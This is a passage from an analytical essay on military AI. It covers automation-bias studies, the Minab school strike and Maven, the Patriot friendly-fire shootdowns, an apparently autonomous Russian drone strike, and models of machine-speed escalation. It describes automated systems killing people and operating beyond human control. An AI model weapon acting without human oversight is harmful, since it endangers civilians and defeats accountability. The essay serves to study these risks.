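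If the officers are right, the targets did not require such quick reviews. +972 reported that the military often attacked suspects at home at night, which it could have done a day or a week later. Fifty analysts working eight hours a day could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 names in about six and a half weeks. The reviews were short because commanders wanted a continuous supply of targets. Another commander could have used the same software and allowed more time for review.

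### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

More time would have helped only if the officers had used it to look for errors. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks people tend to accept an algorithm's recommendations without checking them. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, at first mostly in aviation.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task that required them to watch gauges and respond to events. Some had a computer aid that prompted them when something happened. The gauges were always right, but the aid was sometimes wrong. When it missed an event, students using it responded correctly only 59 percent of the time, against 97 percent for students who had no aid. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about 65 percent of cases, although the gauges in front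 of them contradicted it and they were free to refuse.

Experience did not solve the problem. In a 1998 study, the same psychologists and a colleague put 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots missed about 55 percent of the failures that the automation had not announced. They also shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although other instruments showed no fire.

A much larger experiment used a military task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers also varied how well tested the adviser was said to be. They then examined whether participants' knowledge of AI was related to how readily they switched.

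People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. Few of Maven's many users can be AI experts, and if soldiers behave like the people studied, a short introductory course could make them worse reviewers than no course at all.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants saw a rapid series of images marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then had to say how one of the images had been marked and whether to fire a missile at it. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50, which is no better than guessing. It was reasonable to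 take advice because the images were hard to remember, but less reasonable to rely so heavily on a robot whose accuracy nobody had shown them.

None of these experiments tested military staff doing their own jobs. Trained targeting officers might do better, or they might do worse after seeing a system make a thousand correct recommendations. More important for the second premise, none of the experiments compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones. They are good evidence that people defer to machines, but a commander can't use them to estimate how many mistakes an extra ten minutes would catch.

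In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer errors when told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability could therefore make the same amount of review time more useful. It requires an organization that can establish afterward who checked what, which the US military has struggled to do in at least one case. In February 2024, a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official had said that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. But when Airwars and The Independent asked, a spokesperson said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether a specific strike had used AI.

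### The school in Minab

The deadliest known error of the US campaign against Iran involved the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The building had been a school for about ten years but was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the site and the base, the watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. Commercial satellite images showed all of these changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to US Central Command, still listed the building as part of the base, and Central Command's officers reportedly used that entry to prepare the coordinates.

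On February 28, 2026, the first morning of the war, staff at the school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began calling parents to collect their children. A father who had picked up his 10-year-old son heard the explosions about ten minutes later, according to the reconstruction by AP News (2026). Airwars has since identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168.

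The military had several chances to catch the mistake. A US official told AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the finding was not shared widely enough among the agencies that needed it. A separate surveillance tool also detected the changes to the site, but those findings never reached the database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays a CNN investigation.

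In the same article, three sources told CNN that the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". Analysts had not been able to update all the information before the strikes began. The sources are anonymous, and Central Command has not publicly answered the claim. If the sources are right, officials were warned and could have acted, but chose to keep to the schedule.

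It is also unclear whether anyone could have stopped the attack after it began. Just Security describes three missiles hitting the compound in rapid succession, with the second striking a prayer room where the principal had moved the children. AP could not verify how many munitions hit the school. Just Security asks whether officers knew the result of the first strike before the later missiles arrived, or had programmed the whole sequence in advance. The missiles were Tomahawks, and recent versions can be given a new target in flight, but that helps only if someone is watching the original target closely enough to see children.

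### People, software or haste

Early speculation blamed AI, particularly Claude, for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, rejected that explanation after speaking to former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the base was a deliberate target from a list that Central Command had compiled over decades, and that human analysts had missed or failed to record the school. AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets, and would probably have caught this error if someone had used it to compare old and new images. A scan of Iranian business listings was enough to find the school.

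Albergotti's sources also described a human review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They said reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. CNN's later reporting weakens that defense, because if the platform warned that its data was old, reviewers had a reason to doubt it even if they did not know about the school.

By September, reports from inside the Pentagon's own investigation gave AI a larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. The newsletter's headline is stronger than that list because it mentions only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target,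 according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believes a human made the final call. This is compatible with Bloomberg's report, since a person could have approved Maven's recommendation.

How much Maven's recommendation mattered depends on where it came from. If the software only passed on the DIA's label, it did not create the error. But a person may have found an old label more convincing when it appeared as the output of a modern system, an effect Just Security calls a "false aura of analytical confidence". The experiments on automation bias make this plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened here.

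Other critics blame the people who cut oversight. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had worked on updating its lists of protected buildings. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told AP that the lists were known to be out of date and that the work stopped when Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth slashed the office. An opinion article in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram makes a similar case against Hegseth and claims that Maven generated about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with a staff of roughly 20. The staffing figure appears to come from the Army's earlier exercises, and there is no good evidence that it describes the war. The essay *Kill Chain* blames the deaths on "automated bureaucratic machinery" rather than on Claude.

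Errors like this happened before Maven. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it had relied on an outdated map. The campaign against Serbia was much slower than the one against Iran, so these mistakes can happen without a high pace of combat, but a high pace can multiply them. If one in 1,000 targets in a database is actually a school and nobody re-verifies the entries, a force that attacks 100 targets will probably hit no schools, while one that attacks 13,000 should expect to hit about 13.

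The reports suggest that a shortage of time contributed, but that it came from decisions made before the war rather than from the speed of the strike. The building had been in plain view for a decade. A reviewer with an internet connection might well have found the school in half an hour, but probably would not have found it in a whole day with only the DIA's entry. There was no routine requiring someone to check a second source before a target went on the list, and there were too few people to carry one out.

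The government has not published the evidence that would test this explanation. President Trump said on March 7 that the strike was "done by Iran", which is not known to have Tomahawks, while Hegseth, standing beside him, said only that the matter was under investigation, as ProPublica reported. Within days, newspapers reported that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to a report carried by the television station KEYT, and an official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers. In late June, Trump was still saying "I don't think it was us." By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

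In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since. Without it, outsiders can't tell how long anyone spent reviewing the site, what they had on their screens, or who dismissed the alerts.

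Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare the target database automatically with public services such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for a person to review. That would give reviewers the independent source they lacked at Minab and take little of their time. But the targeting platform reportedly already had alerts about old data, so the new flags would help only if commanders let someone delay a strike because of them.

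## Why systems fail in settings they were not built for

The database entry for the Minab school was accurate until a fence went up between the building and the naval base. After that, the entry was not updated as the site changed. The third premise in the case for concern is the broader claim that systems err more when the setting differs from the one their makers planned for.

### Distribution shift

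Many newer military systems learn from examples. To build one that recognizes tanks, engineers feed it thousands of labeled images and adjust it until its labels match theirs. They then test it on images they kept back. The test score is a good guide to performance in the field only if the system receives similar images there, in similar proportions. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use.

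A new setting may change how things look, as when snow covers the tanks, how common they are, or what they mean. A pickup truck with men in the back might be a good sign of a militia in one war and of farm workers in the next. A simple classifier gives no warning of any of these changes. If its only labels are "tank" and "truck", it will label a combine harvester as one or the other, possibly with high confidence.

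Systems that follow hand-written rules can fail when conditions differ from what their designers assumed, just as trained systems can fail when conditions differ from their training data. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls such rule-based software "brittle" when it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. John Hawley is a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot air defense system and similar systems.

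In war, new terrain and new sensors change how images look, so a model trained on daytime video of desert roads may do badly with thermal images of a pine forest. Sometimes engineers can't get realistic training examples at all. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that nobody has a large set of data on real nuclear attacks, so an AI system for detecting them would have to learn from simulations.

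A firing range contains little besides targets, so a system that works there may fail in a city, where civilians and friendly forces are also present. It must tell targets apart from buses, ambulances and the army's own vehicles. Friendly vehicles can be hard to identify when both sides use similar equipment, as in Ukraine, where both armies drive Soviet-designed tanks.

Jamming hides a signal in noise, and spoofing replaces it with a false one, so the data can be wrong before the software processes it. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) warns that rapid adoption leaves little time to test systems against every such condition.

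Software also faces harder conditions in war than in most civilian uses, because opponents adapt and target its weak points. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Russia's V2U drones use visual markings to coordinate in groups. An opponent who learned the pattern could try painting it on other objects to mislead the drones. Test results for a military system can therefore go out of date even if the software has not changed.

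### The same detector in two places

Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of hostile objects and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. What an alarm is worth depends on how many of the objects are hostile to begin with. If that share is *p*, the share of alarms that are correct is

0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)).

The table applies this to 100,000 objects.

| Share that is hostile | Hostile objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
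|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | 50,000 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| One in 10 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| One in 100 | 1,000 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| One in 1,000 | 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% |

The detector is the same in every row and always labels 99 percent of objects correctly, so a test report that gave only its accuracy would not reveal the problem. A crew that learned to trust its alarms in an exercise where half the objects were hostile would be wrong to trust them ten times out of 11 in the last setting.

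Engineering alone can't easily fix this. If one object in 1,000 is hostile, then for alarms to be right 99 percent of the time, the detector can wrongly flag only about one harmless object in 100,000, a rate a thousand times lower than before. Designers can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but then it misses more real threats, and a ship may not survive one missed missile.

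A second check helps much more, provided it is independent. If a second detector has the same error rates but errs for unrelated reasons, and it also flags the object, the chance that the object is hostile rises from 9 percent to about 91 percent. A second detector that makes the same mistakes as the first adds almost nothing.

The example understates the problem in one respect, because it holds the two error rates fixed. In a new place, harmless objects may also look more like hostile ones, in which case both kinds of shift occur together.

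### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. A Patriot battery combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the jet had just begun its descent when the battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery crew. The battery sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defense.

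The rules for recognizing an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide. The board thought the rules should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The crew had also trained on generic threats, and had not been trained to spot false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

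The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, shot down near Karbala on April 2. Accounts of the shootdown differ. According to US Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command center all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command center ordered a launch.

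According to Hawley, after the Tornado was shot down, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker picked up the F/A-18.

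On either account, the extra confirmations do not seem to have been the independent checks that would have made an alarm more trustworthy.

### How far the setting was to blame

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the US secretary of defense, concluded that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software seemed "a poor match to the conditions" in Iraq. The procedure was largely automatic and operators were trained to trust the software, which suited heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

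Those numbers resemble the bottom row of the table. Patriot was far better than the imaginary detector, mistakenly shooting down about one aircraft for every 20,000 friendly sorties. But two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing friendly flies. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft. When the Army fielded it in 1984, official guidance was to avoid the automatic mode, but the guidance changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that found 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let operators' skills at tracking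 other air traffic atrophy.

Besides the new setting, old faults also played a part, and they would have been dangerous in any crowded sky. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very badly, as the Defense Science Board noted it had in many training exercises. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, and the British board found that a working transponder would have prevented the engagement. Central Command attributed the misidentification to that failure, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

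The system operated in conditions that its automatic logic was unsuited for, but people in the Army already knew about those conditions. Near misses had been reported in 1991, and Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992.

Patriot also did well against ballistic missiles, the threat it was deployed to stop. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and no ballistic missile harmed the coalition. A more hesitant crew might have saved the Tornado, but the same hesitation could have let a real missile through. The panel still recommended more operator oversight and control, because it expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and hostile aircraft arriving at the same time.

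### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on August 24 that AI had guided the drone without an operator, citing Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out their evidence.

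The drone was a Molniya, one of a group of about six. Investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none was transmitting radio signals. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars each. One minicomputer was unencrypted, so the investigators could examine its code and the stored terrain images that kept the drone on course. They said the code showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognize.

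They believe that an operator sets a place to attack, such as a gas station, and that the drone chooses a particular object on arrival, probably propane tanks in this case. But a person picks the target with the "last-mile" guidance that both sides already use widely, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026).

The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody could steer the drones or call them off. Times reporters saw the wreckage of two drones and photographed the module in each. The evidence that a drone selected its own target is weaker. A drone with no radio could instead be flying to a fixed point or homing in on a stored picture of one particular object. The claim depends on how the Ukrainian experts read the software, and Ukraine has an interest in people believing it. Meduza also notes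 that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

On present evidence, the drone very probably flew its last stretch beyond anyone's control and probably chose which object to hit. If so, it was an autonomous weapon, although people had chosen the gas station. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) overlooks that choice by calling the drones "completely beyond the control" of their operators.

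The drone in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) may not have been the first of its kind to kill. The article reports only that experts believe these were the first such deaths inflicted by Russia. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian test drones killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, with no human oversight.

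The strike offers some support for the third premise, but it is imperfect evidence. According to The Insider, the drone never reached its target because it couldn't get around a building near the gas station. That is a failure of navigation in a cluttered street rather than of recognition, and there is no public record of which obstacles its makers had tested it against. Ukraine says Russia had been using the city, Zaporizhzhia, as a testing ground for these drones since May.

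The recognition software may have worked as its makers intended. A propane tank at a gas station looks much like one at a military fuel dump, and a camera that recognizes propane tanks can't tell which it is or who is nearby. Moffett argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime, even though the civilians were not the target. That argument would also apply if the drone had flown over the building and hit the propane tanks.

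The unencrypted module also gives Ukraine a chance to adapt. If Ukraine knows which objects the software looks for, it can hide them or put out decoys, and the drone's results in Russian tests will then be a poor guide to its performance in combat.

### Four routes into combat

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, describes four ways that AI comes into use before armed forces have worked out how to use it and trained people to do so. Each way leaves different conditions untested.

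Senior leaders sponsor and fund some military AI programs. Project Maven went from training its algorithms to live use in under a year. More recently, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to companies such as OpenAI and Google, avoiding the usual procurement delays. Such programs get the most scrutiny, but they also give a tool to many users at once. India's Akashteer air defense network went into service in 2024 before its procedures were fully written down.

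Militaries also test systems in exercises. At Talisman Sabre in 2025, allied forces tried ConductorOS, a decision-support tool from the company BigBear.ai, in live-fire, amphibious, air and naval operations. Developers learn quickly from such exercises, but Kreps warns that the results may make a system look readier than it is if the exercise lacks the stress and unpredictability of a real opponent. The mix of objects may also be unrealistic, since organizers have little reason to fill an expensive range with hundreds of harmless vehicles for every target.

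Units also adopt tools on their own, which Kreps calls "shadow" use. For instance, soldiers may draft intelligence summaries with a commercial language model that no one has checked for security or reliability. Kreps's main example is a US soldier in the Pacific who paired a reconnaissance drone with an attack drone to improve targeting, which is more an improvised tactic than a use of AI. A closer parallel is Telegram, a messaging app that Ukrainian soldiers used to coordinate because it was convenient, until the government banned it from official devices in September 2024 for fear that Russia could use it to track movements.

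The last route is updating software during a war. Developers of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield awareness system, added features such as automated target recognition while units were fighting, and updates arrived in days rather than months. The setting is real, but each update slightly changes the system that users have learned to judge.

Russia's drones don't fit neatly into any one of the four. CSIS reports that Russian designs often start with civilian engineers outside the established defense industry, and that the state expands production only after the designs have worked in battle. This is an efficient way to find out what works against Ukrainian jamming, but it also exposes people on the ground to the weapons while their faults are still being discovered.

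Kreps proposes common rules for acting on a system's confidence scores, which could allow immediate action on high-confidence identifications and would require human review of medium-confidence ones. NATO members now apply different thresholds, so common ones would help allies work together. But as the alarm example shows, a score that meant "99 percent likely to be hostile" in testing could mean 9 percent in a place with few hostile objects. The rules would then allow immediate action on alarms that are mostly false. Common thresholds would be safe only if someone recalibrated the scores for each setting.

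### Why armed forces might avoid these failures

Horowitz objects that much of the worry assumes militaries will act against their own interests. "Most important, militaries want their systems to work," he writes, and a system with large safety flaws does not work well. Modern armed forces test their equipment strictly, and the US military has held back from adopting AI partly because it is hard to validate in critical systems. People also make deadly mistakes, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

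Recent events support the last point. On December 4, 2026, a US aircraft shot down an American F-16 in the Middle East after Iranian drone and missile launches, and the pilot ejected safely. In *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, Toropin (2026) lists earlier cases, including three F-15Es that Kuwaiti air defenses shot down in March. He does not mention AI in any of them. In 2003, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

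The argument from self-interest is strongest for nuclear weapons, which are Horowitz's subject, because one error could be catastrophic for the side that makes it. It is weaker for a cheap drone that flies toward an enemy city. If the drone hits the wrong building, the army that launched it loses very little and may not regard the result as a failure. Patriot also fits the argument poorly, because the Army did not want to shoot down allied jets but still dismissed the warnings it had.

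Another reply is that war exposes faults quickly and gives people strong reason to fix them, as with Delta. After 2003, the Army added checks before a Patriot engagement and taught crews to question the system's classifications, which Hawley counts as real progress. But he also reports that errors like those in Iraq still occurred in later tests of software upgrades, particularly when events did not go as planned.

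Fast fixes can also create new hazards. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is right, the order to keep launchers on standby, introduced within 11 days of the Tornado's loss, was a sensible safeguard, but it gave "ready" a meaning that the officer in charge did not have in mind. The Air Force then imposed a cruder fix, barring the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. There were no more mistaken shootdowns, but Patriot was effectively out of the fight, and the coalition was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

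A system's makers also need to see its errors to learn from them. If a drone has no transmitter and no other aircraft is filming the strike, its makers may not find out whether it hit a tank, a decoy or a wall. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators were best placed to study the failure.

### Learning how far to trust a system

Horowitz offers a model that could reconcile the two sides of this argument. It compares how effective people believe a technology is with how effective it actually is, and divides the technology's history into three periods.

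At first, people expect too much of a new technology and stop looking for errors, so automation bias is at its worst. Horowitz gives the Patriot shootdowns as an example. Accidents and disappointments then lower people's expectations while the technology continues to improve, which produces a "trust gap" in which people reject tools that would help them. Union generals did this in the American Civil War when they preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to better repeating rifles. With more experience, people's expectations come to match the technology's performance, which Horowitz calls calibration.

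The model predicts that the danger is greatest early on, when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious faults. It also implies that distrust has drawbacks. A warning system that gave leaders extra minutes to spot a false alarm would be useless if nobody believed it. Horowitz acknowledges that a little too much distrust may still be healthy with missile warnings.

Horowitz calls the model notional, and its curves are not plotted from data. He built it to think about nuclear stability. Some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of hype. Accidents can set adoption back, so progress through the periods is not guaranteed.

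The history of the Patriot missile system only partly fits this pattern. Overconfidence before 2003 gave way to distrust, when the Air Force withdrew permission to fire. But the Army was cautious at first, in 1984, when its guidance advised against automatic mode, and it became overconfident only after an apparent success in 1991. In 2017, 33 years after the system entered service, Hawley still did not think its crews had enough training to supervise it properly.

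A larger difficulty is that, in the model, a technology has only one level of effectiveness at a time. The alarm example shows that the same detector can deserve great trust in one place and very little in another, so users whose trust is well calibrated can become overconfident when they move. Hawley writes from experience that trust in automation "will always be situation-specific" and that crews have to learn when extra scrutiny is necessary. He and Horowitz both recommend better training, which Hawley says should include hard cases that stretch an operator's understanding. Operators need time with the system to learn this, but Hawley found that the Army's routine personnel practices moved Patriot operators on before they became truly proficient.

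## When automated systems on both sides react to each other

The Patriot mistakes of 2003 killed three people but did not escalate, because the victims were allies and did not shoot back. The fourth premise concerns errors that an opponent responds to. Its first half is that an error can spread from one side's machines to the other's before people can stop it, which in the extreme case would produce a flash war. No flash war has happened, so the argument that one could relies mostly on reasoning and on an analogy with a stock-market crash in 2010.

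### Two swarms in a crisis

The scenario Altmann and Sauer described in 2017 begins in a severe political crisis, when both governments believe war could break out. Each has deployed a swarm of armed drones close to the other's. One swarm's sensors pick up something that looks like the start of an attack. The cause might be sunlight glinting off metal, which the software mistakes for a rocket flame, a sudden turn by an enemy drone, or a malfunction.

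The control software has a fraction of a second to respond. It can move its drones out of the way, or attack before the enemy destroys them. If it attacks, the second swarm detects a real attack, so checking the evidence more carefully would not hold it back. Evasion is not entirely safe either, because a sudden movement could set off the second swarm.

During the Cold War, a training tape loaded by accident and, in a separate incident, sunlight reflecting off clouds produced false warnings of nuclear attack. In both cases, people had time to check and found the mistake. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow also had a hotline. When two opposing swarms are a few hundred meters apart, people have no time to check a warning or call the other side.

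Altmann and Sauer also argue that nobody could test such an encounter beforehand. An army can fly its swarm against a mock enemy, but it does not have the real enemy's software. They conclude that two fully autonomous swarms would interact unpredictably. They do not estimate how often a false alarm would occur or how often the software would attack rather than evade, so the scenario shows how a flash war could start but not how likely one is.

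### A simple model of the exchange

Whether the fighting grows depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. Suppose each response is *g* times as strong as the last, so that after *n* responses the exchange has *g*ⁿ times its original strength. If machines respond every two seconds and people need 120 seconds to intervene, there will be 60 responses before anyone can step in. With *g* = 1.1, the exchange grows about 300-fold. If *g* is 0.9 instead, the last response has only 0.2 percent of the original strength, and the exchange has died out without human intervention.

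The table shows the strength of the exchange after 120 seconds, as a multiple of the first attack.

| Time between responses | Rounds in 120 seconds | *g* = 0.9 | *g* = 1.1 | *g* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 60 | 0.002 | 300 | 37 billion |
| 10 seconds | 12 | 0.28 | 3.1 | 130 |
| 60 seconds | 2 | 0.81 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

Whether automated systems on both sides escalate depends on the rules that govern their responses. If they do escalate, their speed affects how far the escalation goes before people can intervene. If both sides' rules make each response weaker than the action that prompted it, faster systems only end the exchange sooner.

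The two sides may follow different rules. If one answers every attack with 1.2 times its strength and the other with 0.8 times, each pair of responses multiplies the strength of the attacks by 0.96, so the exchange shrinks. One side can therefore stop a spiral alone if it is willing to respond to every attack with less force than it received.

A rule that seems safe can fail if the sensors are wrong. Suppose software is set to respond at 90 percent of the strength of each attack, but overestimates every attack by 25 percent, so it actually responds at 112.5 percent. If both sides' software did this, attacks would be almost 1,200 times stronger after 60 rounds, even though both sets of designers had chosen a rule that should have made them weaker. Such misjudgments are more likely in a new setting, which connects the third premise to the fourth.

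Pricing software has produced a spiral of this kind. Altmann and Sauer recount that in April 2011, the programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. Two simple rules could produce such a price even if neither program was designed to reach it. If one seller always charges 1 percent less than the other, and the other always charges 25 percent more than the first, every pair of adjustments raises the price by about 24 percent. The price took weeks to climb, nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in.

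### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The stock-market case was faster and did more damage. Prices were already volatile that day when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company could have sold them in one block or had a person manage the sale, but it used a program. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

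High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, then began passing them rapidly among themselves. This "hot potato" trading created a lot of volume but little net buying, according to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010). The selling program based its sales on volume, so it sold faster. For example, if hot-potato trading doubles the volume from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, a program that sells 9 percent of volume raises its sales from 1,800 a minute to 3,600, even if there are no new buyers.

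The E-mini fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, waiting orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

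The original program kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause had worked by interrupting the back-and-forth trading long enough for buyers to return, even though nobody had switched off the program that started the trouble.

Uncoordinated pauses made things worse in the market for individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell these shares had set their systems to pause if prices moved too far. Each pause protected the firm that made it, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of 2:40.

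The official inquiry, documented in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, found that the big sale triggered the crash. The inquiry drew on early analysis by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), who found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders' software sped up the fall by taking the last remaining orders at each price before slower traders could react. In the model, the big sale was the first shock, and the high-frequency traders raised *g*.

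### Why a war has no exchange to pause it

The Chicago exchange could halt all E-mini trading at once because E-minis traded only electronically, on its own system and under its rules. Altmann and Sauer point out that states have no such authority above them. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, also made this comparison in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), writing that regulators can take a stock offline when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields lack such fail-safes.

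Two governments that both wanted a pause would still have trouble arranging one. They would have to agree on when it began, and whichever side stopped first would be exposed if the other did not. Each could also build a pause into its own software, but the share dealers' experience suggests that a safeguard that makes sense for one party can harm others. In a war, an enemy could exploit the gap it leaves.

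The length of the pause would also be a problem. An advisory committee that reviewed the crash thought the five-second stop had worked well but worried that it could be too short if big news were moving the market, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. There was no such news on May 6, but there probably would be in a military crisis, since by the second round one side really has attacked the other.

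Scharre said in an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours that he expects machine control to spread beyond missile defense until swarms of thousands of drones on both sides respond to each other along a whole front. People could then change the overall plan but not direct each action, like a coach on the sidelines. Some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outpaces human control a "battlefield singularity".

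Scharre expects rivalry to drive this growth, as the fifth premise suggests, but he is describing a long-term trend rather than a present danger. He says the change might take several decades and that militaries can choose how they use the technology.

### What could stop a real exchange

In a real exchange, the two sides would run out of weapons before reaching the 37 billion in the table. In 2016, the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones. If two swarms of about that size fought under the model's rules, starting with a single drone and *g* = 1.1, they would use about 200 drones in 32 rounds, or a little over a minute, and have almost none left.

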